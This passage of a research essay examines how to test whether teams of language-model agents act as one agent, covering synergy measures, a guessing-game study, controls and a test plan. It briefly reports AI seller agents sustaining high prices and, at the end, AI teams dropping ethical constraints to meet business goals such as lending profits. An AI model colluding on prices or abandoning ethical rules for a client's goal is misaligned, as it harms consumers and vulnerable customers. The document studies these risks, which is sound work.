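| Five patient agents | 3% |

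The change in the third row is the closest to cutting a communication channel. A single agent setting both prices could use the better-informed seller's data for both, so it would have little reason to lower them. The drop in prices therefore suggests that the sellers are not acting as one agent. The last three rows also suggest this, since an owner of five competing sellers would not charge less than an owner of three. The second row is weaker evidence about unity, because making an agent short-sighted changes its goal.

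How a seller uses the model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards competition when they faced each other. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than their costs. Anyone looking only at average prices could mistake that for cooperation.

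### Recovery without a shared goal

The Q-learning sellers recovered from nearly every disturbance without pursuing a joint goal. A team can do the same if its designer has built in redundancy. Suppose three coders each write the same module independently, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that at least one version works is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one coder disappears, the chance is still 1 − 0.2² = 96%, although the remaining coders have done nothing differently and may not know that anyone is missing.

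A system can resist disturbance because it ignores its surroundings. Cherep and colleagues describe a comparison between walking robots controlled by trained neural networks and robots that repeat a fixed rhythm. When the sensors became unreliable, the trained robots performed much worse, while the others kept walking because they had never used the sensors.

The experimenter therefore has to look at what the remaining members do as well as what the team delivers. One way is to test the team without the missing coder under two conditions. In the first, the other members respond freely. In the second, the experimenter replays their actions from an undisturbed run. If three coders were duplicating one another's work, the team will succeed about 96% of the time in both conditions. If only the missing coder was writing the module, the replay will always fail, and any success in the first condition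 must come from another member taking over the module.

Duplication also doesn't help when the goal changes. If the customer now wants a different module, three coders who ignore the change will all deliver the old one.

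## Is the group more predictable than its members taken separately?

Replaying some members' actions requires the ability to rerun the team, but information measures require only a log of what each member did and when. These measures compare how well the members' actions jointly predict an outcome to how well each member's actions predict it separately.

### Mutual information and synergy

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* from learning *X*:

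*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

The mutual information between two agents' choices is zero if the choices are independent. The earlier comparison between one-agent and two-agent models of a pair of coders already used this quantity. When the pair's failures were evenly spread, the one-agent model's average log-probability was higher by 0.065 nats (about 0.09 bits), which is the mutual information between the two coders' choices.

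Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at ½, so each coin alone gives 0 bits about the outcome. Seeing both reveals the outcome, so together they give 1 bit. That bit is synergy, information that several variables give together and none gives alone.

Members can also carry the same information, which is redundancy. If two coders have read the same instruction, either one's work reveals what it said. Information that only one member carries is unique to that member. For two members, the total splits into four parts:

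*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy,

where *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₁ and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₂. These are three equations with four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the parts separately. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*).

The choice of rule affects the synergy score. Suppose a change ships only if both a coder and the reviewer approve it, and each independently approves half of all changes. Together, their decisions give 0.81 bits of information about whether the change ships, and each decision alone gives 0.31. By the rule above, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply a different rule to the same logic. They count as synergy only the information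 someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either decision alone, which comes to 0.31 bits. Both figures are valid, but researchers can compare only scores that use the same definition.

The matching coins have the maximum possible synergy even though nobody is coordinating them, because the synergy comes entirely from the rule that defines the outcome. A test of a team therefore needs an outcome that depends on how the members behave over time, such as what the group does next.

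### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built such a test around a guessing game. In each round, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

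Agents that all reason the same way get stuck. Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 87, and each agent guesses the midpoint of the range that is still possible. All ten guess 25, then 12, then 6, then 9, then 8. Each agent now knows that 9 is too high and 8 is too low, and there is no whole number in between. The group can succeed only if its members guess differently, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8.

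Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first, plain set gives agents the goal of helping the group reach the number and recommends a midpoint search. The second set adds a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third set also has personas, and adds an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

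### The measures

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 87 and a share of 8.7, a guess of 9 becomes +0.3 and a guess of 8 becomes −0.7. The group variable *V* is the group's error, the total minus the target. Riedl then reduces each quantity to two levels, high and low. Below, *X*ᵢ,ₜ is agent *i*'s adjusted guess in round *t*.

The first measure, emergence capacity, is the synergy that two agents' current guesses have about both agents' next guesses:

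Syn(*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ; (*X*ᵢ,ₜ₊₁, *X*ⱼ,ₜ₊₁)).

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median.

The practical criterion asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

If the current error gives 0.5 bits about the next error and each of the ten agents gives 0.02 bits, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The sum across agents counts information they share more than once, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy. If ten agents moved in lockstep and the error were perfectly predictable, the error and each agent would give 1 bit, and the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

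The coalition test takes three agents at a time and calculates

*I*₃ = *I*((*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ, *X*ₖ,ₜ); *V*ₜ₊₁) and *G*₃ = *I*₃ − (the most that any two of the three give).

*I*₃ measures how much information three agents together give about the group's next error, and *G*₃ measures how much of that information the third agent adds beyond the best pair. The group's score is again the median.

Riedl compares the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One control randomly reassigns the guesses within each round among the agents. This keeps the totals the same but removes any habit of a particular agent, such as always guessing high. A score that falls under this control depends on which agent made which guess. The other control disrupts the order in time, so a score that falls under it depends on that order.

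### Results

The p-values below come from tests of whether scores exceed zero after correcting for the scores that shuffled data would produce. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that individually pass on emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
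| *I*₃ | *p* = 0.974 | *p* = 0.846 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *G*₃ | Slightly above zero (*p* = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

All three conditions show signs of synergy, which are weakest in the groups told to think about others. These are also the only groups in which three members' guesses contain significant information about the group's next error. Since *G*₃ is about zero in these groups, the best pair's guesses contain nearly as much of that information as all three members' guesses. Riedl's explanation is that agents who receive only group feedback adjust to the group as a whole instead of forming relationships with particular members.

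Agents differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and even more consistently when told to think about others. Some agents referred to their personas' invented lives, and one drew on its persona's experience of corralling cattle. The particular mix of personas in a group made no detectable difference.

None of this made the groups significantly more successful. Riedl also looked for an indirect benefit through synergy. Failing groups play for longer and so have more time to develop synergy, so Riedl measured it over the first ten rounds only and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). The instruction to think about others raised success through synergy by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below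 zero to 7 points (*p* = 0.053). This is weak evidence of a benefit, especially as overall success did not differ significantly.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The last two columns pool all the groups for each model.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, thinking about others | Practical criterion, pooled *p* | *I*₃, pooled *p* |
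|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

For three of the four models, personas alone gave the highest success rate. Emergence capacity was significant for every model in the pooled test, but the other measures gave conflicting results. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck in a loop once the feedback no longer fit a midpoint search. It would write that 8 was too low and 9 too high, reread the instructions and start again. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once.

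### How can 3.5% be overwhelming evidence?

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the individual GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the about 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both can be true because Fisher's method uses the size of every p-value rather than just counting how many fall below a threshold, so weak evidence from many groups can add up to strong joint evidence. Suppose all 600 groups had a p-value of exactly 0.2. None would pass the threshold on its own, but the pooled p-value would be below 10⁻³⁰, because without any effect the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

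The pooled test shows that the groups as a population differ from the shuffled data, but it can't establish that any particular group does. A developer would learn almost nothing from a single run about whether a particular software team is integrated, because the test would miss most teams with an effect of this size.

Pooling also magnifies small errors in the method. If the shuffled data differ from real data for some reason other than synergy, the difference biases every group's result in the same direction and the pooled p-value becomes tiny. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are a warning sign because the pooled p-value was 1.000, even though about 3.3% of its groups passed the practical criterion, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1. With no effect and a sound method, a pooled value that close to 1 is as unlikely as one that close to 0. Either those groups had systematically lower scores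 than the shuffled data, perhaps because their members' information overlapped, or the p-values don't behave as Fisher's method assumes.

### Could agents that ignore one another pass?

Measured synergy can be positive even for two agents that can't observe each other or any common signal. If each agent picks high or low at random and repeats its choice in the next round, their current choices together give 2 bits about the next pair of choices, and each choice alone gives 1 bit. Riedl's main definition of redundancy counts 1 bit as shared because the two individual amounts are equal, even though they concern different agents. The remaining bit counts as synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that the simpler minimum rule, which gives the same answer here, can produce positive redundancy for uncorrelated sources.

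Shifting each agent's record in time by a different amount gives a control that removes this false synergy. The shifted data preserve each agent's habits, so they show the same false synergy as the original data, and the difference between the two is zero. Riedl's main text describes a control of this kind, but the appendix describes reordering short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which also breaks up each agent's habits. Agents that tended to stay near their last guess could then show more synergy than the control without affecting one another.

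Riedl reduces the problem by removing each agent's linear trend before the test. A stricter alternative subtracts the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a midpoint search and make no attempt to coordinate. The two corrections can give opposite answers. When Riedl divided guesses into three levels instead of two, the p-values for emergence capacity were:

| Correction | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
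|---|---|---|---|
| Remove linear trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Subtract simulated agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl puts more weight on the second row because it tests for synergy beyond what independent searchers would produce. That is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of many versions of a test is modest support.

Predictability is harder to measure in short games. With two levels per agent, a pair has four possible states in each round, so the analyst must estimate 16 probabilities for the current and next states together from perhaps 20 rounds. With three levels, the number rises to 81. Small samples also make unrelated variables look related. Over 20 rounds, the current guesses of two agents guessing at random would appear, on average, to provide about 0.3 bits of information about their next guesses. Riedl corrects for this by smoothing and by subtracting the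 scores of shuffled data, but acknowledges that synergy remains difficult to estimate.

### One game and one group variable

All of Riedl's results come from one game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models on the same game in groups of 2 to 17. When the feedback included the size of the error, groups of people corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while groups of language models overshot, correcting about 139% on average. People also improved from one game to the next, but the models did not reliably improve.

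The most telling difference was that 19% of human players in large groups with numerical feedback kept the same guess for a whole game, while no language model did. When some players keep the same guess, the others have fewer changes to adjust to. This suggests that the models divided the work much more loosely than people did. It is still consistent with Riedl's finding of stable differences, because an agent can guess higher than the others on average while changing its guess every round.

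Information measures can fail to detect a good division of labour. Suppose nine agents always guess 5 and the tenth searches for the remaining 42. The group will reach 87 within six rounds. The nine constant guesses carry no information, so the tenth agent's guess predicts the group's error exactly as well as the error itself does. The practical criterion is then zero, and so are the medians for emergence capacity, *I*₃ and *G*₃.

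The result also depends on the choice of group variable, *V*. In the guessing game, the distance from the target is an obvious choice. For a software team, *V* might be the number of passing tests, the unspent budget or the number of open tasks, and the team could show synergy for one and none for another. An analyst who tries several variables and publishes the best result has the same freedom as one who chooses a utility function after seeing the data.

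### Synergy as a standard

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to stop calling AI systems emergent on informal grounds. They note that "synergy" means different things in research on the insides of language models, on teams of agents, and on people working with AI. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the system's task. For systems of six or more parts, the full information decomposition is too large to compute, so researchers must use pairs, triplets or summary scores.

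Their guidelines address several of the weaknesses above. Researchers should choose the parts, the group variable and the time step on theoretical grounds, report at least one alternative for each, and test their software on simple logic gates with known answers. They should also state what shuffling preserves and destroys in their data. A positive value of the practical criterion is suspect if the members' terms are all close to zero, because it may then reflect only how predictable the group variable is. Showing that a mechanism joins the members requires an intervention, because synergy in their behaviour does not establish it.

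The proposal would make claims easier to check, but it does not make synergy a test of unity. A group can work well towards one goal without synergy, as the group with nine constant guesses shows. Synergy in this sense also does not mean that a team outperforms its members, and Riedl says the experiment was not designed to show that. Genewein and colleagues treat how much group intelligence many copies of one language model can gain by working together as an open question.

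Similar measures have a longer history in research on people. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) developed a version of integrated information, or phi, to study consciousness. Phi measures how much information a system generates beyond what its parts generate independently. A camera with a million light sensors has no integrated information, because each sensor responds only to its own patch of the scene.

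Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, applied phi to groups. For small groups they used

Φ = *I*(*X*ₜ₋τ; *X*ₜ) − *I*(*M*¹ₜ₋τ; *M*¹ₜ) − *I*(*M*²ₜ₋τ; *M*²ₜ),

where *X* is the state of the whole group, *M*¹ and *M*² are the two parts that depend on each other least, and τ is a time delay. They analysed 68 groups of four people, recording only who was speaking or typing at each moment. Groups with higher phi had higher collective intelligence scores, with a correlation of 0.37 (*p* = 0.003). That accounts for about 14% of the variation between groups. Wikipedia articles of higher quality also tended to have groups of editors with higher phi.

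Engel and Malone acknowledge that simpler measures, such as how evenly people take part, might predict performance as well. They also assumed, without testing, that each group's pattern of interaction stayed the same throughout. Phi also has many possible versions. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, examined hundreds of them and found that only a handful had a minimum of desirable properties.

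### Coupling without a goal

Engel and Malone's third study measured phi in Internet traffic, using samples of 100 machines at a time, and found that it rose over six years. The machines had become more interdependent, but that doesn't show that the Internet had acquired a goal, and Engel and Malone don't suggest that it had.

Two coders can reach the maximum phi for two members with two states each through pointless behavior. Suppose each coder indents its next file with tabs or spaces, whichever the other used last. Neither coder's last style helps predict its own next style, but the two last styles together determine both next styles, so phi is 2 bits. If the coders start with different styles, they will swap styles with every file and never agree.

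Predictability doesn't require a group goal either. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired language-model agents earned a reward for picking the same word. Larger populations were more predictable with every model and pair of words tested, and some reliably settled on the word their members disfavoured. The agents did not know they were in a group. Each tried to match its current partner, which is enough to explain the convergence.

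Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a group that is approaching its target from one that is moving away from it. Suppose a group's total is 20 too high. If the group corrects 77% of its error each round, the next total will be 4.6 too high. If it corrects 250%, the next total will be 30 too low, and the error will keep growing. In both cases the current error determines the next one, so the mutual information between them can be just as high in the second case as in the first.

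Riedl nevertheless describes the groups told to think about others as integrated, goal-directed units, meaning that their members' guesses carry joint information about the error they are meant to reduce. Riedl adds that such structure also arises in simple learning systems and in contagion, and does not imply sophisticated cognition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* repeats the stronger wording, citing the experiment under emergent collective agency as a case of agents organising themselves into goal-directed units with roles that nobody assigned. But the agents in every condition were told the group's goal, and those in the third were also told to complement one another, though no particular agent was told to guess high.

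A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. Only 20% of the groups told to think about others finished before round ten, compared with 22% of the plain groups and 25% of those with personas alone. So the groups with the strongest joint information about their error were no closer than the others to behaving like one competent searcher. This benchmark is demanding for agents that cannot talk and don't know how many they are, and failing it may reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of unity.

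A more direct test would change the target halfway through a game without telling the agents. If a group uses its error to adjust, it should widen its search when the feedback no longer fits the range it had narrowed down, then close in on the new number. The experimenter could then check whether the groups with the most synergy before the change are the ones that recover.

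## How is a unified team told apart from a leader, a script or copies of one model?

A guessing group can find a new target without being unified, for example if one member does all the searching. A team can also look like one agent because the designer's workflow fixes the outcome, because its members are copies of one model and so act alike, or because they all follow the same written instruction.

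Each explanation relies on something that an experimenter can change. For the software team, the predictions are:

| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right | Result if the team is one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner decides and the others carry out | Swap in an equally able planner that prefers documentation to features | The team writes documentation | The others keep the team working on features |
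| The workflow fixes the outcome | List the features in the opposite order | The team builds different features | The team builds the same features |
| Copies of one model act alike | Run the members on different models | Their choices stop fitting together | Their choices still fit together |
| Everyone follows the same text | Reword the instruction, or give each member only part of it | Behaviour changes with the wording, and each member follows its own part | Wording makes no difference, and members combine their parts |

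### Replacing the leader

Silencing the planner is a poor test of whether it leads the team, because this also removes its work and knowledge. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) treats silencing an agent and substituting other actions it might have taken as different measurements, and calculates the gap between them. Replacing the planner with one of equal ability but different preferences isolates the effect of its preferences. The experimenter should then replace the other members in the same way. If a new reviewer shifts the team's choices as much as a new planner does, the planner isn't the only one deciding.

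A designated leader can also have little effect on a group's results. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) kept the agents and their method of combining answers fixed, and varied only the rule a controller used to tell them to explore, revise or accept. One rule accepted answers that met a standard and sent the rest back for revision. Across 12 combinations of model and task, its accuracy was always within 1.3 percentage points of a simple vote on the agents' first answers. Under that rule, the group was about as accurate as it would have been without the controller, which an organisation chart alone would not show.

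Leaders matter more in some other teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a better model in the lead role raised the team's score by 20.9% with the same cheap workers, and a second upgrade raised it by a further 15.4%. But *MECoBench* (2026), which tests teams in simulated physical environments, found that a team with a strong leader and weak workers had a success rate only slightly above the average of the rates for an all-weak and an all-strong team. Both results concern whose ability limits the team, not whose goal it pursues, so the replacement planner needs different preferences, not just a different model.

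### One agent with tools?

If the members simply obey the planner, the planner's goal predicts everything the team does, so the team passes the predictive test for being one agent. It is less clear whether that agent is the team or just the planner.

*ODSA* (2026) describes an extreme case. An orchestrator keeps the only running record of the problem, and each worker is a fresh call to the same model that sees only the problem and its assignment. The workers write every solution, but the orchestrator alone decides what to try next and when to stop. The ten-agent team in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) is similar, with nine workers that cannot see one another or choose their own experiments. Each of these systems seems most naturally described as one agent whose tools are language models.

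Whether to call a team unified when it follows its leader's goal is partly a choice of words, but the choice matters in practice. Inspecting the members one by one can reveal a leader's goal, but not a goal that no member has. It is therefore better to reserve "unified" for teams whose goal differs from the leader's or survives the leader's replacement. A team that overruled its planner after the planner stopped pursuing working features would qualify, even though the planner normally leads it.

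### Reordering the workflow

In the earlier example, the three features take 50, 30 and 20 units to build and are worth 10, 5 and 4 points. With 70 units left, a single agent scores 14 points and a workflow that takes the features in the order listed scores 10. If the experimenter reverses the list, the workflow will build the third and second features and have too few units left for the first, so it will score 9, while the single agent will still score 14.

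The new order must leave the task possible, so the experimenter can't put the review before the code. The members should also know that the order is arbitrary, since otherwise they might reasonably take it as the customer's ranking.

### How alike are copies, and how alike are different models?

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers that match out of habit from answers that match through coordination by changing only the reward. Sixteen language models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming any city. Participants either had no reason to match an unseen partner, gained only by matching, or gained only by differing. The table gives the percentage of pairs with the same answer.

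| Pair | No reason to match | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to, so matching choices are weak evidence that a team is unified. A successful division of labour is better evidence, because it requires different choices and similar models tend to make the same ones. One model, Gemma3-27B, gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when different answers were rewarded. Telling models that their partner was an exact copy changed agreement by only about 2 percentage points.

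The same three rewards would work for testing two coders who cannot communicate and must each pick a module. If their choices match only out of habit, they will agree equally often under all three rewards. A change in how often they agree rules out pure habit, but it does not show that they act as one agent, because separate agents with a common reward would also respond to the change in reward.

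Replacing copies with different models removes only part of the similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

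Studies from 2026 also found modest differences between families:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier benchmarks. On a harder one, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems.
- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.
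- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine votes worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8.

If the models in a mixed team still act alike, the reason may be what they have in common. Choosing more diverse models can help limit this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a correlated-failure score of 0.167 for the fifth of model pairs that scored lowest on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.086 for the highest fifth. Differences in meaning between the models' answers did not reliably predict correlated failure.

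Mixing models also changes what the team can do. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined two models did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight comparisons. Maini and colleagues found that mixing made behaviour in the guessing game more varied but did not improve results. A mixed team's worse score is therefore not evidence that the original team was just a set of copies.

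### Teams that never met

A more direct control is to run each member alone, with the same prompts, and combine the recorded actions into a team that never interacted. This artificial team has the similarity that comes from shared training and text, but no coordination. If it looks as unified as the real team, shared training and text are enough to explain the real team's apparent unity.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a claim that language models' answers have become nearly uniform. The original researchers compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the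 original similarity threshold. Ordinary pairs still passed two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity was real.

A related control replaces teammates' messages with irrelevant ones. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let agents revise their answers after reading their teammates' answers, their own earlier answer, or other agents' answers to different questions. Rereading their own answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and reading teammates' answers instead changed the result by at most 3 points, so most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from answering again. For the software team, the experimenter could send one coder messages from another team's run and check whether that coder's work still fits with everyone else's.

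Few team studies rule out the possibility that a team seems unified because its members are copies of one model. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, tests five models, but every member of a team runs on the same one.

### Splitting the instruction

Shared prompt text or a shared random seed can link members' behaviour even if they never communicate. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Independent answers from one model showed no such groups, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Members of a team should therefore have different seeds and differently worded instructions.

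A team that follows a common instruction can still be unified if the instruction sets a goal, such as "Deliver the most valuable features." Most teams probably get their goal from text like this. But if the instruction fixes the actions, as in "Build features in the order listed," members who follow it would look coordinated without pursuing anything together.

Splitting the information among the agents distinguishes the two. Suppose the planner knows only how many points each feature is worth, and the coders know only how many units each one takes to build. With 70 units available, building the most valuable features first yields 10 points, and building the ones that take the fewest units first yields 9. Building the first and third features yields 14, but choosing them requires both halves of the information, so a team that does this reliably must have combined them.

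### One agent in every role

If a single agent can play all four members, the team may seem to have been one agent all along. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this substitution with GPT-4o mini, now an old model, by having one agent take each role in turn within a single conversation. On six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, the single agent's scores ranged from 1 point above the original team's to 3.7 points below. With workflows designed for a single agent, it equalled or slightly beat the team on all six.

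Its Proposition 1 explains why. It assumes that tools always give the same result for the same input, that the visible history determines whose turn is next, and that the model's outputs involve either no randomness or the same random draws in both cases. Under these assumptions, the team and the single agent give the same model the same role instructions and the same history at every step, so each next message has the same distribution in both cases, and so does the whole transcript.

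But the proposition holds for any set of roles, including ones that conflict. A model that plays two coders who keep overwriting each other's work will reproduce the conflict. So if one model can match a team, the team didn't need separate copies, but it may still have had more than one goal. The proof also assumes that every role sees the full history, while members of many real teams have private notes.

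Other studies compare the scores of single agents and teams that use the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, and the best kind of team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams scored higher only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context they summarise. Teams can match a single agent when it makes poor use of a long or noisy context.

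*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared one agent with four team layouts across 260 configurations and found that coordination helped less when a single agent already did well alone. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a team's score by that of the best single agent with the same budget. A ratio of 1 means that working together brought no gain.

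That ratio measures skill, so a unified team could score 0.9 because its messages use up budget, while four rivals racing for the best solution could score 1.2. In a test of unity, the single agent is more useful as a model of how a unified team would behave. The experimenter can give one agent all four members' tools and the team's goal, put it through the same changes as the real team, and check whether the two make the same choices.

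### A test plan for the four-agent team

1. Before any runs, the experimenter chooses the outcomes to record, such as which features ship, what each member spends and who does each task. The permitted goals are also fixed in advance, for example any combination of the features' value and the unspent budget.
2. The experimenter writes three models that give a probability to every outcome. In the first, one agent chooses all the members' actions. In the second, each member pursues its own score. The third is a script based on the workflow. A version of the one-agent model in which only the planner's goal counts covers the leader explanation.
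3. The models are fitted to ordinary conditions, such as budgets of 80 and 100 units with several sets of feature costs, and then frozen.
4. The frozen models predict 12 conditions of other kinds, including wasted budget, a missing member, a new planner, a reversed feature list, mixed models and a split instruction.
5. The experimenter first tries the procedure on three teams with known answers: one agent with everyone's tools, four agents with competing scores, and a fixed script. If it misclassifies any of them, it isn't ready for the real team.

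Suppose the team has 70 units left in one of the new conditions, and each model gives 80% to its favoured outcome and 10% to each of the others. These invented results come from 60 runs:

| Features built | Runs | One agent | Several agents | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 42 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| First only | 12 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Second and third | 6 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **Average log-probability** | | −0.85 | −2.09 | −1.89 |

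Guessing equally among the three outcomes would score −1.10, so only the one-agent model beats guessing. More runs of this condition would provide little evidence about the others, so the experimenter should count conditions as well as runs. If two models were equally good overall, a given one would win at least 10 of 12 conditions only 1.9% of the time.

For example, Bertalanič and Fortuna used data from teams of up to five agents to fit a formula for how many independent answers a team provides, then used it to make predictions for teams of up to 30. The formula's average error was at most 12%, compared with at least 31% for the two rival formulas.

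With eight fitting conditions, 12 test conditions and 60 runs of each, the plan takes 1,200 runs per team, or 4,800 including the three known teams. The possible results would count as follows:

| Result | Verdict on unity |
|---|---|
| The one-agent model wins in most new conditions, including those with a new planner, mixed models and a split instruction | For |
| The one-agent model wins until the planner changes, and the team then adopts the new planner's goal | Against a collective agent, for one agent with tools |
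| The several-agent model or the script wins in most new conditions | Against |
| The team that never interacted fits the one-agent model equally well | Neither |
| Two models predict equally well, or none beats guessing | Neither |
| The team fails only where its members lack the ability or information to succeed | Neither |

When two models tie, the experimenter can look for a condition where their predictions differ and run that next. For example, if the one-agent model and the script both predict the first and third features, raising the third feature's cost from 20 units to 40 may separate the two predictions.

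## What have studies of AI teams found?

Nobody appears to have carried out such a plan on a real team of language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims, usually to test whether teams are safer or more capable than single agents. Some of these studies give a team and a single agent the same model and the same brief. If the team acts as one agent with the goal in that brief, it should make choices similar to the single agent's.

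Experiments with AI coding teams cast doubt on a claim by Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026). In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, they argue that a coding team's planner, executor and reviewer have no objectives of their own, so the whole system is the smallest unit that acts independently.

### Teams that drop ethical constraints

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical rules. They tested five models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They took their ethical standard for written proposals from Claude's constitution, a set of principles that Anthropic publishes and trains its models to follow.

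Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another in rounds, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues modelled each client's request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include low-income and minority households that often refinance or pay late fees. The single agent received the same request, a list of the consultants' roles and an instruction to imagine their discussion before writing.

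In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who could communicate only by asking one another to approve finished work. One job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down. Neither job had a solution that could fully meet both of its goals.

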